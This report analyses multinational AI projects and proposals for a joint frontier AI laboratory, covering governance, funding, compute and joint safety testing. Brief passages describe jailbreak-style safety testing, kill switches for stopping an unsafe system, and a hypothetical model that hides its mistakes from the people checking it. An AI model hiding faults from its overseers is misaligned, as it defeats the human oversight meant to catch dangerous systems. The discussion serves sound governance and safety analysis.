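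In projects with several institutions, the funding application settles many decisions in advance. Ten German research centres, universities and companies, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, built OpenGPT-X's model. The grant agreement gave each partner a role. TU Dresden, for example, evaluated the model. Fixing roles this way avoids some of the bargaining that slowed BigScience, but partners may find it hard to move work or money when the technology changes. A developer at the National Library of Norway said that rival organisations will work through a public institution because it favours none of them.

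In most of the 14 projects, outsiders had little say until after release. Anyone can test or adapt a published model, but training one requires expensive chips and closely coordinated engineers. Joint AI projects are therefore often less collaborative than one would expect from their lists of contributors.

The study interviewed only one or two people per project, and they may have described their own decisions favourably. Because it started from popular models, it also left out projects that collapsed before releasing anything, which is another case of survivorship bias. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, but the study still reports how much power the company had over BigScience. The researchers were struck by how rarely safety came up in the interviews.

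### Europe's consortia

OpenEuroLLM is similar to OpenGPT-X but larger. Twenty European companies, universities and computing centres began the three-year project in February 2025, led by Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague. It has a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU, and uses Europe's public supercomputers. The partners aim to publish a family of open models covering all the EU's official languages. In 2025, with a related project called HPLT, they released 38 small models of about two billion parameters each, most of them trained on a single language. These models are far too small to compete with commercial ones, but researchers use them as a reference when comparing datasets.

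In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition to build a larger European model, with more than 400 billion parameters. On 19 June it selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises an openly available model that works in all 24 official languages and performs at the forefront of AI. A single lead company should be able to settle disputes faster than 20 equal partners, much as France did when it led Ariane.

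BLOOM's record shows why the size requirement is a weak target. EUROPA could reach 400 billion parameters and still produce a poor model if it ran short of training text, computing time or skilled staff. ITER's milestones had a similar flaw because they did not measure whether parts fitted.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries and the Commission launched in December 2026, has more money. It has private pledges of €800 million over five years in addition to the governments' computing time, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Its non-profit laboratory will study new designs for AI systems, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves.

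EFAI may already be late. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, described plans by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that would launch in the first quarter of 2026. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* described that project as a non-profit laboratory, like EFAI, with models of the physical world among its early priorities. The project probably became EFAI, in which case the launch slipped by about eight months while more countries joined.

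CFG urged the founders to agree on a clear mission, a way to share resources, suitable security and flexible governance. Sharing resources may be the hardest, because governments control the chips and private partners control most of the money, so either side could halt the laboratory. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, is on EFAI's advisory committee. Scientific advisers can judge proposals, but somebody else has to decide whose project waits when there aren't enough chips.

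Galileo's first plan failed partly because it lacked paying customers. EFAI's donors do not need such customers, but they could still break a five-year pledge if their profits fall or their interests change.

### Competing teams and a narrower partnership

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is funding competing teams instead of a consortium. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) announced a €125 million competition in which ten teams receive computing and other support for 24 months from July 2026. Up to three winners will go forward in autumn 2028, and SPRIND hopes each can then raise €1 billion.

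With equal shares, each team would have about €6.25 million a year. OpenEuroLLM's budget averages about €620,000 a year per member, although its computing comes separately. SPRIND can also drop a weak team without renegotiating an agreement with the others. Dropping a weak partner is much harder in a consortium that depends on every partner's contribution.

Competition helps most when nobody knows which idea will work. If each of ten teams independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 89%. But the teams may duplicate work, and if success requires €100 million, ten teams with €12.5 million each will all fail. SPRIND's plan for €1 billion investments reflects this, since the competition pays only for the search for a working idea and private investors would have to pay for scaling it up.

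In a smaller partnership, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent on 15 October 2026 to develop a model that would learn from billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now use a chain of separate programs to turn signals from the collider's detectors into a description of the particles. A single model might perform all these steps and also flag unexpected events.

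CERN already has the data, specialists and a clear use for the result, which EFAI still has to find. But CERN's convention requires it to make its results available, while Mistral sells access to AI, so the partners will need to agree on who may use the trained model. A statement of intent leaves most such questions for a later contract.

### How far 100 million GPU-hours go

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that EFAI will have 100 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). The figure needs confirmation because Le Fil IA publishes AI-written summaries of other outlets' articles, in this case one from FrenchWeb.

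100 million GPU-hours a year would be equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Training BLOOM took 1,082,990 GPU-hours, so EFAI could repeat that work about 92 times a year, and more often on newer, faster chips. This is a lot of computing by academic standards.

The largest commercial sites have far more power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in operation, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Le Scao and colleagues put the electricity used to train BLOOM at 433 megawatt-hours, which works out at 400 watts per chip. At that rate, EFAI's 11,400 chips would draw 4.6 megawatts, or about 0.5% of the power at Colossus 2. However, BLOOM's chips are several years old, and the 400-watt figure covers little besides the chips. At 2,000 watts each, a generous allowance for a newer chip and its share of the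 server, EFAI's chips would draw about 23 megawatts, or 2.4%.

EFAI's chips may also be spread across several countries. Chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, which is much faster inside one building. If seven countries each provided an equal share, every site would have about 1,630 chips. Seven teams could easily run separate experiments, but training a single model across all the sites would be much harder. This matters less for a laboratory looking for new designs than for one trying to build the largest model, although having more chips also lets researchers test more ideas.

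The value of this computing is unclear too. The private pledges come to €800 million, and Telecompaper puts the initial funding at just over €1 billion. If the remaining €200 million or so represented five years of computing, each GPU-hour would cost about €0.40, far below what cloud companies usually charge. Either the governments will supply much of the computing on top of the €1 billion, or they have put a low price on it. The European Spallation Source also had difficulty valuing contributions when its members paid in components.

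### Testing the same model in several countries

Governments have also tried to test AI models together, which costs much less than building a model. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The institutes are public bodies that examine advanced AI for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download, for the network's first exercise. The tests covered its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in how testers ran the exercise changed the results.

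In an invented example, two institutes ask the same model the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One shows it five solved examples first and accepts any reply that contains the right letter, and the model scores 86%. The other gives no examples and accepts only a single letter as a reply, and the model scores 79%. A minister who saw both figures might think one country had a worse version of the model.

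Singapore led a second exercise in 2025. Nine of the ten founding members took part, all except the United States. Testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Both an AI system and human speakers judged the answers. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the agreement between the AI judge and the humans also varied by language. Part of any difference between countries could therefore come from the judge rather than the model.

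A third exercise examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The testers checked whether the agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud, or could hack computer systems. Because methods for testing agents were new, the testers treated the exercise mainly as a way to improve them.

The exercises have changed the institutes' advice on testing. After the language tests, for instance, the institutes recommended adapting translations to local culture, checking an AI judge's instructions before relying on them, and giving human judges clearer guidance. The exercises have had less effect on the models. The first two used models that companies had already released, so the results could not have delayed their release.

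Members' commitment has varied as well. The United States helped lead the first exercise but not the later ones, although most of the leading developers are American. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that fits most of the work done in the exercises.

*Norway and Britain's AI Pact* (Teige, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom and Norway signed a separate statement of intent in Oslo on 12 November 2026 to explore joint testing. The statement also covers secure hosting for public-sector computing. Two countries can agree on a method faster than ten can, but they will learn less about how a model behaves in other languages.

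### Shared test software and agent protocols

Shared software removes one cause of conflicting results. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, an open-source program for testing models, which it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of questions, a procedure for getting answers from the model, and a rule for scoring them. Institutes in different countries can run the same file, so they use the same questions and accept the same answers. If the scoring rule is wrong, though, every institute that runs it will make the same mistake.

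Other organisations write tests for Inspect, but one government institute controls the main program and pays for much of the work. The CVE list of software flaws also depends heavily on one government, but Inspect's users are better protected because its tests would still run in a fork, a separate copy of the program that others could maintain.

Companies have begun to share the standards that connect AI agents to other software. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, which gives AI applications a common way to use tools such as calendars and databases. Connecting five applications to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors without a common protocol, but only 25 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

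OpenAI and Google adopted the Model Context Protocol in spring 2025, while Anthropic still controlled it. That June, Google gave its own protocol, for communication between AI agents, to the Linux Foundation. In December, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A board of paying members sets the new body's budget and decides which projects to admit, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

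The Model Context Protocol succeeded before it had joint governance, so its early success is evidence of good timing and a useful design by one company. The foundation may help keep rivals involved, because Anthropic can no longer change the terms alone. Employees of the largest companies still have the most time to work on the text, as they do at the IETF. A clearer test of the foundation will come when a proposed change would help outsiders but cost its main funders money.

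### The five measures applied

| Measure | BLOOM | OpenEuroLLM | Joint tests | Inspect | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered at all | Yes | Partly: small models in 2025 | Yes, three exercises | Yes | Yes, by one company |
| On cost and time | Yes, within its computing grant | Too early: work runs to early 2028 | Mostly small exercises without a public baseline | No joint baseline | No joint baseline |
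| Used | Yes, mainly by researchers | Mainly as a reference for researchers | Yes, by the institutes themselves | Yes, by testers outside the UK too | Yes, by rival companies |
| Still alive | No: the project ended, though the model remains available | Yes | Yes, under a new name | Yes | Yes |
| True to purpose | Yes | So far | Partly: better methods, little control over releases | Yes | So far |

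EUROPA, EFAI, CERN's partnership with Mistral and the British–Norwegian agreement are too recent to judge, except perhaps on whether they are on schedule. Funding for the OpenEuroLLM consortium ends in early 2028, and SPRIND will choose the winners of its competition in autumn 2028. By the end of that year, governments should be able to compare the results of the two approaches.

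## Arguments from these precedents to a joint frontier AI project

None of the joint AI projects under way has built a model that rivals those of the leading companies. People who want governments to build such a model together usually argue from an older project. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes CERN as a way to pool expertise and money for research on a scale that no single country could afford, and asks whether a similar approach could work for governing AI. The underlying argument is that CERN worked because of certain features, a joint AI project would share them, and so the AI project would probably work too.

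### Where the argument can fail

CERN's history alone can't establish which features made it work. Cost-sharing can't explain why CERN succeeded and ELDO, a rocket organisation, failed, because ELDO's members shared their costs too. Central control over contracts is a more plausible explanation, but governments agreed to it where they had little military advantage to lose. A new project could copy the rule and still fail if its members didn't trust the central managers enough to follow it.

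People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different things, so it is also unclear which features a joint AI project would share with CERN. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes merging frontier AI efforts into one highly secure project. Other people mean a new European laboratory that competes with the existing developers, a shared supply of chips for universities, or an institute for safety research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a CERN for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, that would coordinate safety research. He has also called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. CERN's record is some evidence for an open research institute, but much weaker evidence for a merger of private companies, which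 CERN never attempted.

CERN succeeded in that it delivered its machines and kept to its purpose. To succeed, a joint frontier AI project, even one with CERN's features, would also have to keep up with competitors and make a safe product.

Suppose a minister is 70% sure that central control explains CERN's success, 60% sure that a joint AI project could adopt it, and 70% sure that it would have the same effect there. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 29%. The project might still succeed for other reasons, but CERN's example would not be a good reason to expect success.

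*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* adds that a comparison can be useful even if it makes no such prediction. The 43 works it reviews also use nuclear history as a source of concepts, as a guide to what would not work, and as evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. ELDO is similarly useful to AI planners, although nobody wants to copy it.

### What the proposals would set up

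The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025) is a blueprint for a European institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies, as the American research agency ARPA did for the forerunner of the internet. In-house staff would do the work that needs secrecy or close cooperation. A board of member countries would have final control. Two expert boards would advise it, one on whether the work fits the mission and the other on building and releasing larger systems. The first members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The think tank's first report on the idea, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over three years.

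This institution would have less in common with CERN than its name suggests. It would license its technology and guard its models against theft, whereas CERN publishes its results. It would be a joint undertaking under EU law. A joint undertaking also supervised Galileo's failed concession, so the legal form alone is weak evidence that the project would succeed.

William MacAskill's plan for Forethought starts from Intelsat instead. MacAskill calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. One or more companies would build the models under contract, with training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Members would stop training frontier models outside the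 project. The draft treaty in the appendix is looser and would allow outside training above 10²⁷ calculations if the project approved it and could verify that the model would not learn to automate AI research.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep the rules, and 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so the American share of the votes would depend on who buys the 23%. The table counts only shares held by countries, and includes the reserved 10% only in the last row.

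| Who holds the 23% for sale | Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Could the US alone reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| Companies and governments, half each | 78.5 | 66.2% | Just short |
| Only governments | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| Only governments, and the reserved 10% also votes | 100 | 52.0% | No |

Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could make them alone in the project's early years. MacAskill's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), which would prevent this. The draft treaty omits that condition, so negotiators who worked from its text would lose the allies' main protection.

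*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally reach agreements with adversaries. Ministers could stop after the pilot at modest cost, much as they made the second Schengen database pass formal tests before relying on it. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive until only the richest companies and states can pay for it. The case for a joint project would be much weaker if better algorithms made training cheap, or if developers could train models across many scattered sites.

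### Critics and replies

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, wants an international body to study the risks of AI but thinks a copy of CERN is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring countries that quickly agreed on a purpose with no military or commercial side. Several later closed national physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Frazier doubts that governments would do the same for AI, because South Korea, France and the United States each want to lead the field. Members would also disagree about the task, for example whether to only test companies' models or also develop ways to make them safer.

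Frazier prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published research instead of running laboratories. Experts and governments sent more than 142,000 comments on drafts of its fifth report, and this openness to criticism gave the report authority. Such a body would be far cheaper than a laboratory, but companies keep much of their AI research secret, and a review on that scale could be out of date by the time it appeared.

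Frazier's objection is strongest against a worldwide project. MacAskill's nine founders are allies and would earn a return on their money, so they would not need CERN's purely scientific purpose. But countries outside such a small group might distrust it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. One explanation in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* is that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China could see a project with a 52% American share in the same way, even though MacAskill would invite it to join later.

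*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. The paper warns that in a race, America could lose, the rivals could go to war, or people could lose control of the AI. An allied project with much larger training runs might provoke this race. MacAskill concedes that his plan would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this because a project far ahead of the rest could pause without being overtaken.

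Other critics would have governments start by agreeing on what nobody may build, then create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. They argue that a joint laboratory would be one more competitor, and probably a slow one, unless the other developers stopped, and that if the others did agree to stop, most of the gain in safety would come from that agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes halting dangerous advances until developers can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep using today's safe applications.

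Inspections require the United States and China to agree, which may be harder than getting a few allies to share a laboratory. But MacAskill's plan also needs inspectors, because without them nobody could enforce its limits on training outside the project. Belfield's plan includes an IAEA-like agency for the same reason, and would let only countries that follow the agency's rules import advanced chips. Inspectors would have fewer firms to watch than in the nuclear industry, because many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

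Another alternative is for companies to keep developing AGI, with no new international organisation. Governments would promise not to seize the companies, and investors, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy shares, some with voting rights. Supporters argue that company law is familiar, that this could happen faster than a treaty, and that a purely American government project would exclude almost 96% of the world's people. COMSAT, the company that managed early Intelsat, was a partial precedent, because the public owned half its shares.

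This plan depends on a promise that the host government might break once AI became vital to its defence. Shareholding would leave people in poor countries with little influence, and would not by itself slow an AI race. A member could also paralyse the project through the ordinary courts, as one did to the AFRINIC registry for years. Supporters reply that the plan should be compared with what governments would otherwise do, not with an ideal world project.

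Critics in Europe complain that official plans fall far short of CERN. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, an article from the International Centre for Future Generations, says that previous proposals focused too narrowly on using AI in science. The think tank, by then called the Centre for Future Generations, adds in its 2025 blueprint that the EU's "AI Factories", which give start-ups and academics computing time, could each buy at most about 5,000 leading chips, while companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. EFAI's initial funding of just over €1 billion is about 3% of what the think tank asked for. Even the full request, spread over three years, is less than half of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. The think tank answers that new methods can partly replace money, since the Chinese company DeepSeek did well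 with modest resources.

### How close the precedents come

Intelsat is the closest precedent for an American-led AI project whose private rivals are already ahead. In 1960, AT&T told regulators that it planned its own international satellite system, and it led in some of the technology. According to Forethought, Congress created COMSAT instead, and the government pressed AT&T to favour satellites over new cables. But the American government controlled every rocket that could launch AT&T's satellites, whereas private companies own most AI chips and already sell their models worldwide.

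A European laboratory would be more like Galileo, which arrived when GPS was already free. Phones can combine the two systems to get a better position fix, but a second-best AI model may find few users.

The American and British scientists who built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project worked under extreme secrecy, but Soviet spies still obtained their ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that similar security around AI would leave rivals close behind, with little time for safety research. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are even easier to steal than a bomb design, and a thief with enough chips can run the copied file immediately. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal groups from stealing its models, let alone foreign states.

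MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless six founders consented. This would protect a stored model if the host seized it, but chips normally need the decrypted weights to run it. Secrecy between partners also causes problems, as ELDO's engineers found with their British guidance units.

The closest parallel to an AI project whose design changes within months is the second Schengen database, whose requirements kept changing while the contractor was building it. CERN also worked in a fast-moving field and coped better. Its members let their contributions rise automatically because nobody could foresee what the physicists would need, and they expected no guaranteed contracts in return. An AI project could also let contributions rise automatically if parliaments accepted an open-ended bill.

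The terms of membership can also become outdated. Intelsat's members began renegotiating theirs less than five years after signing. The first terms MacAskill proposes could last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first.

Intelsat is again the nearest case on commercial value, because its members expected a financial return. Forethought puts the market for satellite communications at around $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and argues that a bigger prize makes agreement easier, since even a small share is worth a great deal. In Simcoe's model of standards committees, by contrast, members hold out longer when the winner gains more than the rest. Both can be right, because members can easily divide a common profit by their shares, while only one or a few companies would get the contract to build the model, just as American firms got most of Intelsat's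 contracts.

On military use, ELDO is the closest precedent for a joint AI project, because the military value of rockets led each government to keep control of its own part. Intelsat avoided some of this trouble because the armed forces set up separate satellites, although American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information. An AI project can't separate military from civilian uses so easily, because a model that finds software weaknesses can help both a hospital's security staff and an attacker.

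Forethought proposes limiting membership, ideally to the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence. MacAskill's later plan adds four more countries, including Japan. Frazier notes that American law keeps Japanese nationals out of sensitive US government-sponsored research, and that American officials have doubts about how well Japan protects secrets.

### Stopping an unsafe system

If a joint project built a safety-critical AI system, its members would need a way to stop it. MacAskill's draft treaty lists releasing a model as a major decision, but not pausing its training. An ordinary majority would decide on a pause, so the United States could refuse one that all its partners wanted.

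Their remaining power would be the kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill does not settle whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, and each of the nine had a 1% chance per year of triggering a shutdown by mistake, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 9% per year. If all nine had to agree, the host could block any shutdown, including one meant to stop the host. Requiring three founders to agree would avoid both problems, though they would need a quick way to share evidence.

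The proposals also differ on who would certify the system as safe. The draft treaty requires extensive testing but names no outside body to judge the results. The Centre for Future Generations' expert boards would only advise the member countries. Belfield separates the developer's role from the regulator's more clearly. Developers might have to argue in advance that a training run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do, and regulators could later refuse to authorise a release or demand more tests. This is closer to the French regulator's role at ITER. But ITER is a licensed operator under French law, whereas an AI project created by treaty might have legal immunity unless the treaty gave an outside regulator authority over it.

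An outside regulator would depend on the partners to report many of the faults. For example, a company holding 3% of the project might find that a model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking it. The company puts the chance of a €100 billion disaster at 5%, which makes the expected loss €5 billion in total, including €150 million for the company. Reporting the fault would delay the release and cost the company €200 million. The company would do better to stay quiet, although everyone else would be far worse off.

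Nobody has tested whether partners in a frontier project would report faults. The nearest evidence in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* is Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety methods with Russia and China. Simple methods were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust because each side risked revealing its secrets. A partner might therefore report that a test had failed but not explain the training method that caused the failure. Even without military secrets to protect, CERN's managers were late in telling their council about the collider's cost overrun in 2001.

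### Building a model or building safety tools

Governments could instead leave the models to companies and jointly build tests, monitoring software and standards. CERN's conditions are easier to meet for this work because members could publish most of the results and would have less profit to divide. They would also not have to be first, since developers would still need a joint test that arrived a year late, while a model that late may already be obsolete. A country usually benefits when its rival uses a better safety test, but a rival's better model may threaten it.

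A joint institute for safety research would be more ambitious, with its own chips and engineers and agreements with companies for access to their models. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most dangerous systems, so it might offer them joint appointments. Visiting researchers could also copy the weights, but for many tests they only need to send questions to a model and read its answers. Studying how a model works inside does require the weights, though researchers can often use an older model.

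Some safety work still needs secrecy. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could teach someone how to make one, and a company could train its model to pass any test it had seen. Standards are also slow to write, as the committee drafting them for the EU AI Act has shown.

A safety institute would differ from CERN mainly in that it would borrow the models it studies, while CERN owns its accelerators. A similar arrangement, Europe's reliance on American rockets, worked well for scientific satellites but not for a communications satellite that might compete with Intelsat. Unless the law required them to give access, companies might likewise share their models readily only until a test threatened to delay a release.
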